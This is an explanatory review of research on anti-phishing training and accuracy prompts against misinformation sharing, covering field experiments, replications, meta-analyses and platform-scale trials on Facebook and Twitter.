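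A plain warning made no difference in an experiment by Junger and colleagues in a Dutch shopping district. They gave some shoppers a leaflet headed "Beware of Phishing!" that told them never to share personal or banking information, and then asked for their email address and part of their bank account number. Of the 290 people in the experiment, 79.1% gave an email address and 43.5% gave account digits. The leaflet reminded shoppers of the risk, but it did not show them that they could fall for a trick. Gonzalez-Jimenez, Capozza and colleagues (2025), in *Falling and failing (to learn)*, cite earlier studies in which going through a simulated attack itself made people less likely to click on unsafe links. The experience of failing, or the fear of failing again, may therefore help more than the mention of phishing.

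Either way, the tips on the page seem to contribute little. "Training" is therefore a doubtful name for such programmes, since training should leave people with a skill they can use without help. If the benefit comes from renewed alertness and fades when the tests stop, the programme would count as a nudge under Hertwig and Grüne-Yanoff's test of reversibility. An employer might still want it, but would have to judge it as a service that needs constant renewal, and could not treat completed lessons as proof that staff can recognise phishing. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* proposes teaching in separate sessions and replacing surprise tests with announced drills, in which emails are labelled as tests and people practise reporting them.

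Rewards did not work as a substitute for deterrents. Some employees were told at the start that they would get a box of chocolates for correctly reporting a phishing email, but they did not report more emails or fall for fewer. Several interviewees thought reporting was simply part of their job.

### People who keep clicking

*Breaking Bad Email Habits* estimates that clicking on an email and getting the lesson that follows raises the chance of clicking on the next one by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. The estimate comes from 192,840 records, one for each email sent to each university employee between 2016 and 2020. The difficulty was separating the effect of a click from some people's tendency to click repeatedly.

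A person's record affects both whether she clicks today and whether she clicks next time, so the researchers used weights to remove its influence. Suppose 100 people with a history of clicking and 100 with a clean record receive an email, and 40 of those with a history and 10 of those without one click. Most of the 50 clickers were therefore likely to click next time anyway. The method counts each of the 40 as 0.625 of a person and each of the 10 as 2.5 people, so that each group makes up 25 of the 50. It balances those who didn't click in the same way. Any remaining difference between clickers and non-clickers can't come from their recorded history.

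But people also differ in ways that records capture only imperfectly. An accounts clerk who opens invoices all day may be more likely to click every month, whatever happened the month before. The researchers therefore adjusted separately for stable differences, using information such as each person's department, job status and whether they clicked on the first simulated email they received.

| Adjusted for | Estimated rise in the chance of clicking on the next email |
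|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.6 points |
| Past behaviour | 9.8 points |
| Stable differences | 1.4 points |
| Both | 7.1 points |

Adjusting for both gives a larger estimate than adjusting for stable differences alone because the combined analysis uses a simpler adjustment for stable differences, which probably leaves some of them in. Standard software can't combine the weights with the full adjustment. The researchers therefore treat 7.1 points as a plausible upper limit and 1.4 as a cautious lower one.

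These limits depend on the model's assumptions. A lecturer who is overworked for a whole term may click on two emails in a row without the first click causing the second, and neither adjustment fully accounts for that. The result also depends heavily on the choice of method. A common technique that compares each employee only with her own average gave a *fall* of 8.8 points, which would have made the lessons look successful. The researchers reject this technique because each person received only about ten emails, so a click noticeably raises her average and makes her next response look better by comparison.

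The university's rise in repeat clicking among people who had clicked and seen a lesson is compatible with the Florida result. Clicking could make people more likely to click again, with the lesson only partly offsetting this. The university couldn't test this because, unlike the Florida organisation, it had no group that clicked without seeing a lesson.

The rise was larger when the next email resembled the last one. The estimated rise was 4.1 points if the two emails shared none of the persuasive elements that the researchers looked for, such as urgency or authority, and 11.1 points if they shared all of them. A good lesson about a particular email should have the opposite effect. The pattern may mean that someone who is vulnerable to urgent messages stays vulnerable to them.

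Some lesson pages did better than others. When a page had none of the design features that the researchers examined, a click raised the chance of clicking next time by 6.2 percentage points. Pages that appealed to emotion or mental shortcuts reduced this to 1.3 points, and those that also urged people to report suspicious messages reduced it to 0.1, indistinguishable from zero. Marking up the clues in a copy of the phishing email, a popular way of teaching, slightly increased repeat clicking.

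An employer could easily copy the better designs, but the evidence for them is weaker than these figures suggest. Everyone who clicked in the same campaign saw the same page, so there were only 17 campaigns to compare, and their emails and dates differed as well as their pages. A trial would need to randomly assign different pages to people who clicked on the same email. In the university data, repeat clicking was also more common among people who engaged with the lesson than among those who dismissed it. The researchers suggest that a mistake without consequences may embolden people, much like the false sense of security that Lain and colleagues suspected.

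### How quickly the benefit fades

Estimates of how long the effects of anti-phishing training last range from ten days to six months. *Content, Nudges and Incentives* cites a measurement of about 10 to 30 days for the effects of phishing exercises, while Luo reports in *Phish me once, shame on you; phish me twice, shame on me* that employees typically forget their training after one to six months.

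Results vary partly because researchers measure different things. Reinheimer and colleagues (2020) tested how well 409 employees of a German public administration could tell phishing emails from genuine ones. Four months after training, the employees were still significantly better at this than before it, but after six months they no longer were. Reminders using videos or interactive examples then restored the improvement for at least another six months. Such a test draws people's attention to phishing, so it mainly measures whether they can recognise it when they try. A simulated attack during normal work also measures whether they think of phishing at all, and that alertness probably fades sooner than the knowledge.

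This could explain some of the conflict between the trials. The Florida and Swiss studies, which found benefits, tested people within weeks. Lain and colleagues, who found harm, sent eight emails over 15 months, so any alertness would often have worn off before the next one. But spacing can't be the whole explanation, because Ho and colleagues sent emails monthly and still found only a very small benefit. *Evaluating Organizational Phishing Awareness Training on an Enterprise Scale* (Hillman, Harel and Toch, 2023) found that the timing of training before a simulated email made no significant difference to clicks at an Israeli financial institution with about 5,000 employees. That could mean that the training's effect lasted, or that the training had no effect.

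An employer who wants to preserve knowledge could therefore repeat the teaching about twice a year, as researchers do with inoculation boosters. Preserving alertness may take a message about once a month, and lessons that appear only after a click are a poor way to provide it because they reach so few people each month. Help Net Security's *What keeps phishing training from fading over time* (2025) quotes Richard Dubniczky, one of Tóth's co-authors, recommending monthly tests on small, varied groups, with compulsory lessons only for those who fail. He argues that this avoids bothering careful employees, but if the benefit comes mainly from the reminder, they would miss most of it.

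## Accuracy prompts and attempts to replicate them

If simulated phishing helps people mainly by reminding them that phishing exists, a reminder without any lesson might provide much of the same benefit. Researchers have studied this most closely with false news, by testing accuracy prompts. The psychologist Gordon Pennycook, David Rand of MIT and their colleagues argue that such a reminder is often enough, because many people who share false news could have recognised it and would rather not have shared it.

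### The inattention account

Someone who shares a false story may believe it, may know it is false and not care, or may never have considered whether it is true. A reminder to consider accuracy can only help in the last case. Pennycook and Rand (2022), in *Nudging Social Media toward Accuracy*, argue that this inattention explains a meaningful part of the false news people share. Social media feeds mix news with family photographs and cat videos, for which accuracy doesn't matter. They also show how many people liked each post, which draws attention to what others will think.

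Pennycook, Rand and several co-authors presented the main evidence in a 2021 paper in *Nature*. They first randomly assigned people either to judge whether headlines were accurate or to say whether they would share them. When people judged accuracy, the truth of a headline mattered far more than whether it suited their politics, but politics mattered more when they chose what to share. 16% of Republicans thought a false headline about 500 migrants arrested with suicide vests was accurate, but 51% said they would consider sharing it.

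This gap doesn't prove inattention, since some people may knowingly share falsehoods to annoy opponents or cause trouble. But a reminder about accuracy should make no difference to such people. In three further experiments, with 1,158 to 1,286 participants each, the researchers asked some people to rate the accuracy of one politically neutral headline before the sharing task. These people then became more discerning about political news. Asking people how funny or entertaining a headline was had no such effect, so answering a question beforehand was not enough.

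Another experiment estimated how much each explanation contributes. Participants rated the accuracy of every headline just before deciding whether to share it, which reduced false sharing by about 51% compared with the control group. The researchers attributed that part to inattention. Another 33% involved false headlines that people had rated as accurate, which suggests confusion, and the last 16% involved headlines they had just rated as inaccurate. The 51% may be too high, because someone who has just told a researcher that a story is false may be embarrassed to say she would share it, even if she would have recognized it as false without being asked.

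### The limited-attention model

The researchers also expressed their account as a mathematical model. In economics, the utility of a choice is a number for how much a person wants it. The utility of sharing a piece of content *x* is

*U*(*x*) = −*a*₁*β*F*F*(*x*) + *a*₂*β*₂*C*₂(*x*) + … + *a*ₖ*β*ₖ*C*ₖ(*x*)

*F*(*x*) measures how false or misleading the content is, and the *C* terms measure its other qualities, such as how funny it is or how well it suits the person's politics. Each *β* is a preference, the weight a person gives to a quality when she thinks about it. Each *a* is 1 if she is paying attention to that quality and 0 if she isn't. Standard economic models set every *a* to 1. In this model, a person can consider only *m* of the *k* qualities at once, so the *a* values add up to *m*. She is more likely to share content with higher utility.

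Suppose the office worker sees a funny story that flatters her political party. She gives falsehood a weight of 4, politics 2 and humour 1, and can attend to only two of the three. For simplicity, the example assumes that she shares whenever the utility is above zero.

| What she attends to | Utility if the story is false | Utility if the story is true |
|---|---|---|
| Politics and humour | 3 | 3 |
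| Accuracy and politics | −2 | 2 |
| Accuracy and humour | −3 | 1 |

She dislikes sharing falsehoods more than she likes anything else, yet she shares the false story whenever she isn't thinking about accuracy. If she forgets accuracy 60% of the time, she shares 60% of such stories. A prompt that lowers the figure to 40% cuts her false sharing by a third and leaves her true sharing unchanged, without altering her preferences. The example assumes that she can recognise the story as false. If she thinks it is true, *F* is zero to her and the prompt has no effect.

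In the researchers' fitted model, the average participant cared about accuracy at least as much as about politics but often failed to consider it. The prompt also didn't change how important people later said it was to share only accurate news, which fits the claim that it shifts attention but not preferences. But the researchers inferred attention from the same kind of choices that the model is meant to explain, instead of measuring it directly, so the model's good fit is weaker evidence than a separate measure of attention would be.

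### Messages to Twitter users

The last experiment in the *Nature* paper tested real sharing. The researchers looked for Twitter users who had shared links to Breitbart or Infowars, two right-wing websites that publish misleading content. Automated accounts with harmless names such as "CookingBot" followed these users, and the 5,379 who followed back became the participants. Each received a private message asking how accurate they thought one neutral headline was.

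The researchers eventually sent everyone the message but chose each user's day at random, so on any given day they could compare people who had just received it with similar people who were still waiting. This is called a stepped-wedge design. Very few users replied, but reading the message was enough to remind them of accuracy. The analysis counted everyone who had been sent the message, whether or not they read it.

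In the following 24 hours, users shared news from more trustworthy sources. They didn't know they were in a study, so they had no reason to please the researchers, as survey respondents might. However, the experiment measured the quality of the websites people linked to, not the truth of each article. It also covered only people willing to follow an unfamiliar account back, and the researchers couldn't tell when they had read the message.

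Direct corrections had a worse effect. Pennycook and Rand describe another Twitter experiment in which accounts that looked like ordinary users replied to false posts with corrections, and the people they corrected went on to retweet lower-quality news. One possible reason is that a correction publicly tells people they were wrong, while a question about an unrelated headline doesn't.

### The COVID-19 study

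In March 2020, Pennycook and Rand's group tested whether the account also held for health news, where the stakes might already make people careful. For *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media* (Pennycook, McPhetres and colleagues, 2020), they showed 15 true and 15 false headlines about COVID-19 to American users of Facebook or Twitter. In the first study, 853 people either judged the headlines' accuracy or said whether they would share them. The gap between true and false headlines was 0.66 standard deviations for accuracy judgements and 0.12 for sharing.

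The second study, with 856 people, tested the prompt. Half of them first rated one headline unrelated to COVID-19, supposedly for a pretest. Everyone then said how likely they were to share each of the 30 headlines, on a scale from 1 to 6. The control group was more willing to share true headlines than false ones by 0.05 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. In the prompted group the difference was 0.14. The researchers reported that the prompt had made sharing discernment 2.8 times as high.

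That ratio is imprecise because it divides the prompted group's result by the control group's, which was so close to zero that that group's true discernment might have been zero or slightly negative. The absolute gain was 0.039 on a scale from 0 to 1, or about four percentage points if the scale is read as a probability.

The prompt had the most positive effect on headlines that other participants had judged accurate and the most negative on those they had judged inaccurate, with a correlation of 0.76 across the 30 headlines. The inattention account predicts this pattern, since thinking about accuracy should change a decision only if the headline looks true or false to the person reading it.

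### The 2021 replication

Roozenbeek, Freeman and van der Linden (2021), in *How Accurate Are Accuracy-Nudge Interventions?*, repeated the second study for SCORE, a programme that checks published findings in the social sciences. They preregistered a plan to recruit enough people for a 90% chance of detecting an effect three-quarters as large as the original. If they didn't find the effect, they would recruit more people until the combined sample had a 90% chance of detecting an effect half as large as the original. They replaced a few outdated headlines with newer ones supplied by the original researchers.

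The first round, with 701 people, found no significant effect (p = 0.67). After another 882 people took part, the effect was significant in the combined sample of 1,583 (p = 0.017).

| | Participants | Gain in discernment, on a scale from 0 to 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Original study | 856 | 0.039 |
| Replication, first round | 701 | 0.005 |
| Replication, both rounds | 1,583 | 0.015 |

Discernment was 1.4 times higher with the prompt than without it, compared with 2.8 times in the original study. Roozenbeek and co-authors describe this as a reduction of about half, but the absolute gain in discernment was just over a third of the original gain.

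Testing twice also raises the overall risk of a false positive from the usual 5% to more than 8%. The researchers did not correct for this because they had not preregistered a correction. Dividing the 5% between the two tests would set the threshold at 2.5%. The main result meets that threshold, but a simpler comparison of each participant's average scores does not (p = 0.044). A separate Bayesian analysis found the results only 1.7 times more likely if the prompt worked than if it didn't. The replication is therefore modest evidence for a small effect, and fairly strong evidence against one as large as the first study reported.

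Roozenbeek and co-authors also found that the original paper's preregistration had predicted that the prompt would make people less willing to share false headlines, but the improvement in discernment came from greater willingness to share true ones. The article followed the preregistered analysis of discernment but did not mention this prediction. In the replication, people became less willing to share false headlines, while their willingness to share true ones did not change significantly. The difference matters to a platform worried about one dangerous rumour, because sharing more true news does not stop the rumour.

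### The original researchers' meta-analysis

Pennycook and Rand answered most of these points in their meta-analysis of 20 experiments, nine published and eleven unpublished, with 26,863 participants. They counted the replication as a success because the pooled effect was significant, and reported that adding it to their own data made no meaningful difference. In their pooled figures, nearly all the gain came from a fall of about 10% in willingness to share false headlines, which supports the pattern in the replication over the one in the original COVID-19 study.

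The experiments tested several prompts. Some participants said how important it was to them to share only accurate news, some watched a 30-second video, and others read tips on spotting false stories. The most common prompt, rating the accuracy of a single headline, raised discernment by about 60% relative to control. Combining it with other prompts, or having people rate ten headlines instead of one, raised discernment by about 101%. These percentages come from partly different sets of experiments, so differences between the studies may explain some of the gap. According to the pair's review, telling people that others value accuracy did little by itself.

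Pennycook and Rand included every eligible experiment their group had run between 2017 and 2020 in their meta-analysis, and analysed them all in the same way. Ordinary meta-analyses miss studies that researchers never published because the results were disappointing, so this approach is a strong answer to the suspicion that they had published only their successes.

The meta-analysis doesn't answer doubts about features that its experiments share. Only five of the 20 were preregistered, and no part of the meta-analysis was. All 20 surveyed Americans about headlines the researchers had selected, and measured what people said they would share. The researchers excluded 12 other experiments, mostly for sensible reasons, such as having participants from other countries. Two of these used a simulated social media feed, which would have been more realistic, but the software was still being debugged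 and the data were unusable.

Results also varied more than chance would produce, with larger effects on Amazon's Mechanical Turk than in samples that better matched the American population. The prompt had no significant effect among people who failed most of the attention checks, about a third of those tested, which makes sense if they hadn't read it. By contrast, Roozenbeek and co-authors found that the effect was smallest among the most attentive.

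Results from other groups cast doubt on the argument in Pennycook and Rand's review that independent replications add less for online studies than for laboratory ones because it makes little difference who launches an identical survey. In 2021, researchers working partly with UNICEF repeated the COVID-19 experiment with 1,049 people in Kyrgyzstan, 703 in India and 829 in the United States. The table gives the changes in sharing after a one-headline prompt, converted to a scale from 0 to 1.

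| Experiment | False headlines | True headlines | Discernment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pennycook and Rand, 14 experiments | −0.027 | +0.009 | +0.034 |
| Roozenbeek and colleagues | −0.030 | −0.015 | +0.015 |
| Kyrgyzstan | −0.018 | −0.010 | +0.008 |
| India | −0.034 | −0.022 | +0.012 |
| United States, 2021 | −0.030 | −0.006 | +0.024 |

In every row, people became less willing to share false headlines, by similar amounts. But in the four independent samples they also became slightly less willing to share true ones, so discernment rose by less. None of the changes for true headlines is statistically significant, and the small gains could partly reflect chance. Still, the pattern suggests that a prompt makes people a little more discerning and somewhat more reluctant to share anything. The paper on the three-country experiment concludes that the effect on misinformation is probably very small.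 FORRT's *Fighting COVID-19 Misinformation on Social Media*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, rates both that experiment and the one by Roozenbeek and co-authors as "mixed".

### Whether prompts work on conservatives

Roozenbeek and co-authors had also found a significant gain in discernment among Democrats (0.020) but not among Republicans (0.008). The difference between the two gains was not significant (p = 0.28), so this doesn't show that the prompt works better on Democrats. Such differences are hard to detect. If researchers split a sample into two equal halves and compare the effect in each, the margin of error for the difference is twice as wide as for the overall effect, so they would need four times as many people to measure the difference as precisely as the overall effect.

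In 2022, Roozenbeek, van der Linden and others argued in a published letter that accuracy prompts had "little to no effect" on American conservatives. Pennycook and Rand disagreed. In their meta-analysis, the effect did not differ significantly for people who called themselves conservative. The prompts were less effective for people who identified as Republican on Mechanical Turk, but not in the more representative samples. They gave more weight to the representative samples. On Mechanical Turk, Republicans in the control groups had been no worse than Democrats at distinguishing true from false news when sharing, which conflicts with other evidence and suggests that these Republicans were unusual.

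The two sides then ran an adversarial collaboration, in which researchers who disagree plan a study together and agree beforehand which results would support each side. Cameron Martel and colleagues from both sides published it in 2024 as *On the Efficacy of Accuracy Prompts Across Partisan Lines*. They pooled the data from 21 experiments with 27,828 participants and analysed it in 70 ways, varying, for example, how they defined a conservative, which participants they excluded and which prompts they included. This method, called a multiverse analysis, shows whether a conclusion depends on one such choice.

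Prompts improved discernment among Republicans or conservatives in all 70 analyses, which contradicts the claim that prompts have little to no effect on them. The effect was significantly weaker for them than for Democrats or liberals in half the analyses, including when the prompt was a single headline, which one team had chosen as its critical test. The 70 analyses reuse much of the same data, so they don't amount to 70 confirmations, but they make it hard to maintain that prompts fail on conservatives or that party never matters.

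Unequal effects are compatible with the inattention account, because a prompt helps only if people can tell that a story is false, and some groups may believe particular false stories more readily than others. Researchers could test this by asking a separate sample from each party how accurate the headlines seem, then checking whether the prompts work equally well across parties when believability is the same.

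### Other countries

*Understanding and combatting misinformation across 16 countries on six continents* (Arechar, Allen and colleagues, 2023) reports a test of prompts with 34,286 people, using headlines about COVID-19. The countries included Brazil, China, Egypt, India, Nigeria, Russia and the United Kingdom. Prompting people to think about accuracy generally made the headlines they were willing to share more accurate, as did short tips on digital literacy.

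However, *Using Psychological Science to Understand and Fight Health Misinformation*, a consensus statement from the American Psychological Association, reports that prompts improved what people shared in some countries but not in those where more people believed the misinformation. Pennycook and Rand describe the same data as showing the largest effects where the gap between what people believed and what they would share was widest. Both descriptions fit the theory, and both mean that prompts are least useful where false beliefs are most common and that people there would first need to learn how to recognise false claims.

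In 2025 other researchers reanalysed the 16-country data and confirmed that prompts increased discernment. But they also found that people strongly preferred to share headlines that fitted their existing views, and that the prompt did not weaken this preference.

An experiment with social media users in Kenya and Nigeria produced a smaller effect than the American surveys. In an early version of the paper, a prompt to consider accuracy reduced the sharing of COVID-19 misinformation by 4.5% relative to the control group, and tips for spotting misinformation reduced it by 7.5%. In the published version, the reduction from the prompt was 4.9%. Different people responded to the tips and to the prompt, which suggests that the two work in different ways, so a platform might gain by using both.

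### Repeated prompts and how long they work

Pennycook and Rand don't expect the effect of a single prompt to last long, because attention moves on quickly. In their eight experiments that recorded the order of the headlines, a prompt improved discernment by 0.065 for the first four headlines and 0.045 for the rest. The decline across the whole session wasn't quite significant (p = 0.062), and neither was a similar one that Roozenbeek and co-authors found (p = 0.052), but together they make some early fading likely. The effect seems fairly stable after the first few headlines, but a survey of 20 or 30 headlines takes only minutes.

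The Twitter experiment extended the period to 24 hours but was too small to detect any later effect. APA likewise calls the longevity of the effect ambiguous. If it disappears within a day or so, accuracy prompts are just-in-time defences that a platform would have to keep showing, and people habituate to repeated prompts. Pennycook and Rand suggest rotating many different prompts, much as Vance and co-authors changed the appearance of security warnings. They also raise the possibility that repeated prompting could teach people to pause and think about accuracy without a reminder, which would make it closer to a boost than a nudge. To find out, researchers could prompt a randomly chosen group for several months, stop, and compare its sharing with that of people who had never seen a prompt.

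Most of these experiments show equal numbers of true and false headlines, but most people's feeds contain far fewer false ones. *Nudge-based misinformation interventions are effective in information environments with low misinformation prevalence* tested whether this matters by varying the proportion of false posts, and the prompt still worked when they were rare. The prompt was much blunter than usual because the researchers considered the normal effects "small to very small" and wanted one they could detect. It told people that spreading misinformation is widely seen as wrong and that over 80% of American adults think it very important to share only accurate content. It then asked them to rate a headline about a newborn named after an emoji. Social pressure may therefore explain part of the result, and the study doesn't show that a subtler question about accuracy would have the same effect.

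### The habit account

Gizem Ceylan, Ian Anderson and Wendy Wood proposed a different explanation in 2023, in *Sharing of misinformation is habitual, not just lazy or biased*. They argue that likes and comments reward people for posting things that attract attention. After enough repetition, seeing a share button triggers sharing without thought about the consequences. Across their studies, which had 2,476 participants in total, the 15% of people with the strongest sharing habits accounted for 30–40% of the false news shared. Habitual sharers also shared stories that contradicted their own politics, which is hard to explain by partisan bias.

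Both accounts describe people who share without thinking about accuracy. A reminder should help if the cause is a momentary lapse of attention, but it may barely interrupt a strong habit. Ceylan and co-authors tested this by having people consider accuracy before they shared, and concluded that the prompt did not deter habitual sharers.

To support that conclusion, they had to show that thinking about accuracy improves discernment less among people with strong habits. Statisticians call this a three-way interaction, between the prompt, the truth of the headline and the strength of the habit. In an evaluation for its Transparent Replications project, Clearer Thinking (2025) argued that the experiment probably had too few participants to detect one reliably. As with the party comparison, measuring a difference between two effects takes many more people than measuring either effect alone. A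 published reply to the evaluators cited recent work suggesting that sample-size calculations are unreliable for this kind of statistical model. Clearer Thinking answered that its criticism concerned the three-way interaction, which the study's title relies on.

Prompts may fail on habitual sharers even if a weak test doesn't detect it. Pennycook and Rand acknowledge that they don't know how well prompts work on "super-spreaders", who share very large amounts of misinformation, because such people may not appear in their surveys. If habitual sharers accounted for 35% of false shares and ignored the prompt, for example, a 10% drop in everyone else's false shares would reduce the total by only 6.5%.

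Ceylan and co-authors would instead change what platforms reward, so that users form a habit of sharing accurate information. This habit would last, but only if the platform kept rewarding accuracy, or at least did not go back to rewarding whatever attracts the most attention.

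## Accuracy prompts at scale and compared with other interventions

Most experiments on accuracy prompts measure what people say they would share. The main exception sent private messages to Twitter users, which a platform is unlikely to do to millions of people. In *Reducing misinformation sharing at scale using digital accuracy prompt ads*, Lin, Garro and colleagues (2024) tested the more practical method of showing the prompts as advertisements. A team at Meta, which owns Facebook, ran one experiment there, and an academic team ran four on Twitter. The working paper had not been peer reviewed, and its authors had reasons to hope for a good result, since five of the eleven worked for Meta, and two, Pennycook and Rand, had developed the prompts.

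### Thirty-three million Facebook users

The Facebook experiment ran for three weeks in January and February 2023 and covered 33,043,471 American users. Meta randomly assigned half of them to see accuracy prompts in place of an average of 3.2 adverts each, while the other half saw ordinary adverts. The prompts were tips for thinking critically before sharing, a nine-second video about emotional language, a poll on the importance of accuracy, or a message that 88% of Americans care whether the news they read online is accurate.

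Meta counted a post as misinformation if fact-checkers, a panel of users or its own software had flagged it. The prompts reduced the number of people who shared such a post by 1.8% in the hour after their first prompt. The reduction was 2.6% among the 6.5% of users who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment. The researchers found no effect on everyone else, who rarely shared misinformation anyway.

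The prompts did not significantly change how many other posts people shared, and the fall in misinformation was significantly larger than any change in those posts. The number of sharers fell by 1.0% with the tips and by 3.4% with each of the other two versions, but these differences could be due to chance. In a follow-up survey, people in the prompted half were between 1.2 and 2.8 percentage points more likely to say they had thought about the accuracy of posts. This fits the inattention account, although only about 2% of users answer such surveys.

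### What 2.6% means in people and posts

The 2.6% is a relative change. The absolute change can be calculated from the group sizes in the paper's supplement and the average number of posts from its statistical model. The table shows the results per 10,000 people who had shared misinformation in the week before the experiment.

| Per 10,000 recent sharers | Ordinary advert | Accuracy prompt | Difference |
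|---|---|---|---|
| People who shared misinformation within an hour | 219 | 213 | −6 |
| Misinformation posts within an hour | 259 | 251 | −8 |
| People who shared misinformation within three weeks | 7,253 | 7,251 | −2 |

The prompted half included 1,063,530 recent sharers. At these rates, the first prompt stopped about 600 of them from sharing misinformation in the following hour (margin of error about 190 to 1,020) and prevented about 800 posts. Meta therefore showed recent sharers about 1,300 prompts for each post prevented.

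The effect on any one user is negligible. Suppose the office worker is a recent sharer who sees one prompt a day, and each prompt works as well as the first but only for an hour. She would share one fewer misinformation post about every three and a half years. The average recent sharer in the control group would share about 300 such posts in that time, though a few very heavy sharers raise this average.

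With the same effect, a platform that showed one prompt a day to 10 million recent sharers would prevent about 7,500 misinformation posts a day, or 2.8 million a year, without having to check any claims. Whether that is worthwhile depends on the value of the advertising space and how harmful the posts are.

Lin and co-authors argue that the full benefit may be larger, because when someone doesn't share a post, fewer of her friends see it and can pass it on. Some of those friends were in the control group, so the experiment could also understate the effect. But the platform will fill the gap in their feeds with something else, which may be no better.

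Showing the prompts to the right people matters more than choosing the best version. Across the whole sample, Meta had to reach about 26,500 people to stop one from sharing misinformation in the next hour, compared with about 1,750 among recent sharers. But a platform that targets recent sharers may face accusations of discrimination, and an encrypted messaging service can't identify them.

In the survey experiments, accuracy prompts reduced willingness to share false headlines by about 10%. The researchers expected a smaller effect on Facebook, because people scroll past adverts and Meta's measure of misinformation is imprecise. The paper also roughly compares the prompts with direct intervention. When fact-checkers flagged a post, Facebook labelled it, warned anyone who tried to share it and sometimes showed it to fewer people. Sharing then almost stopped. This comparison isn't an experiment,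 and old posts lose their audience anyway, but it suggests that a warning about a particular post reduces sharing far more than a general reminder does. A reminder can, however, work before anyone has checked the post.

### One hour and three weeks

Over the full three weeks, about 72.5% of recent sharers in both halves shared some misinformation. This result can't show how quickly the effect faded. If each prompt had worked for only an hour, 3.2 prompts would have reduced the number of misinformation posts over three weeks by about 0.05%, which is too small to detect with a margin of error of about 0.3 percentage points either way. The experiment does rule out an effect that stayed at full strength throughout, which would have produced a fall of nearly 3%.

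The one-hour result isn't evidence of lasting change either, because a reminder and a lesson may have the same effect for an hour. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that conversations with a chatbot reduced people's belief in misinformation but did not lastingly improve their ability to tell true claims from false ones. By contrast, *Prebunking misinformation techniques in social media feeds* (van der Linden, Louison-Lavoy and colleagues, 2026) reports that the effect of inoculation on Instagram lasted five months.

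Roozenbeek, Lasser and colleagues (2025) found in *Misinformation interventions and online sharing behaviour* that the conclusions of field studies on Twitter could depend on whether sharing was measured over one hour, six hours or 24 hours. Lin and co-authors describe no preregistration for the Facebook experiment, so readers can't check whether they chose the one-hour window before seeing the data.

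### Three prompts a day on Twitter

The academic team tested whether frequent prompts would have a more sustained effect. Between October 2021 and April 2022, it ran three advertising campaigns aimed at 75,763 active Twitter users who had recently shared questionable content. One group had linked to low-quality news sites, one had used hashtags from a Canadian protest against vaccination rules, and one had written about a "deep state". The campaigns ran for 8 to 22 days and showed users about three prompts a day. To limit habituation, the researchers rotated 50 videos.

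Users randomly assigned to the campaigns shared 3.7% less low-quality content than the control group. But the adverts reached only about 60% of them. Assuming the campaigns had no effect on the other 40%, the researchers estimated a fall of 6.3% among users who saw at least one prompt. The 6.3% estimate is a better guide than the 3.7% to what a platform could achieve if it reached all its users.

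An effect can be hard to detect when few of the targeted people see the intervention. Roozenbeek, Lasser and co-authors found no effect in their own Twitter studies, but only about 7.5% of the people they targeted saw the intervention. If it had reduced sharing by 6.3% among those people, sharing across everyone they targeted would have fallen by less than 0.5%.

The Twitter result has several weaknesses. The researchers counted protest hashtags for the Canadian group and links to low-quality websites for the other two. When they counted links for all three groups, the overall fall was 2.4% instead of 3.7%. The share of people's retweets that linked to low-quality sites didn't change significantly, although the researchers consider this a less direct measure.

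They also ran a fourth campaign, aimed at 81,290 less active users who hadn't shared low-quality links recently. It had no significant effect, and including it would reduce the overall effect to 0.8%, which is also not significant. Leaving it out is reasonable, because the Facebook experiment also found an effect only among people who had recently shared such links, but the headline figure then applies only to them.

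The effect did not fade during the campaigns, which suggests that varied prompts can keep working for at least a week or two. The researchers didn't analyse what people shared after the campaigns ended, although their first plan for the Canadian experiment mentioned doing so. Their results therefore support accuracy prompts as a just-in-time defence that a platform keeps running, but provide no evidence that three prompts a day teach people a habit.

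### Nine interventions in one experiment

Separate studies rarely allow a fair comparison between prompts and lessons. If one team finds a gain of 0.04 from a prompt and another finds 0.06 from a lesson, the second team may simply have chosen headlines that were easier to recognise as false. The teams may also have recruited different people or asked different questions.

A megastudy tests many treatments in the same experiment. *Combating misinformation*, a megastudy by the psychologist Lisa Fazio and colleagues, tested nine interventions on 33,233 people in the United States, more than in the 20 experiments that Pennycook and Rand pooled combined. The interventions included four well-known types that work in different ways.

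| Intervention | What people receive | How it is meant to work |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy prompt | A question or reminder about whether content is true | Draws attention to accuracy at the moment |
| Digital literacy tips | A short list of ways to spot false stories | Teaches a general skill, and may also act as a reminder |
| Inoculation | A weakened example of a manipulation technique and an explanation | Teaches people to recognise the technique later |
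| Debunking | A correction of a particular false claim | Teaches a fact about that claim |

Everyone saw the same kinds of health and political headlines, some true, some false and some misleading. Misleading headlines can do great harm without being false. APA cites a story about a healthy doctor who died two weeks after a COVID-19 vaccination. There was no evidence at the time that the vaccine had killed him, but the story became the most shared on Facebook in the first quarter of 2021.

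A wide variety of the interventions made people better at distinguishing true headlines from false or misleading ones. A wide variety also increased the gap between people's willingness to share true headlines and their willingness to share the others. The megastudy concluded that several strategies can work, through different psychological mechanisms, but it did not identify either prompts or teaching as the better approach.

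Measuring belief and sharing separately helps because, on the inattention account, accuracy prompts should affect them differently. People asked whether a headline is accurate are already thinking about accuracy, so a prompt should add little there and help mainly when they are deciding what to share. A useful lesson should improve both, because people who have learned to recognise a false story can use that skill in either task.

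*A Health Media Literacy Intervention Increases Skepticism*, a 2024 trial on cancer news, reports that tips for judging news reduced the share of people who rated a false headline as accurate from 28% to 23%, but also made people more sceptical of accurate headlines. The tips made people less willing to share both kinds, but the drop was nearly twice as large for false headlines, so sharing discernment improved. A second literacy treatment slightly reduced the sharing of false headlines without significantly improving discernment.

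Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024), in *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, found a similar drawback when they compared fact-checks, literacy tips and media coverage of misinformation. This general scepticism would have looked like a success in an experiment that showed people only false headlines.

### What a shared design leaves open

Even when interventions are tested in the same setting, the choice of headlines can favour one of them. Accuracy prompts, for example, should do best with stories that people can recognise as false. *A misinformation playbook sharpens judgement without breeding cynicism* (2026) reports no detectable benefit from an accuracy prompt for unfamiliar claims. A lesson on a manipulation technique might do better with those claims if they use that technique.

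People in an experiment also receive whatever treatment the researchers choose, whereas on a real platform they may scroll past a lesson. *Prosocial Design in Trust and Safety* (2025) points out that teaching people to recognise misinformation requires their cooperation, while an accuracy prompt is a lighter change to the platform's design. A lesson that works twice as well per person as a prompt would achieve less overall if the prompt reached more than twice as many people.

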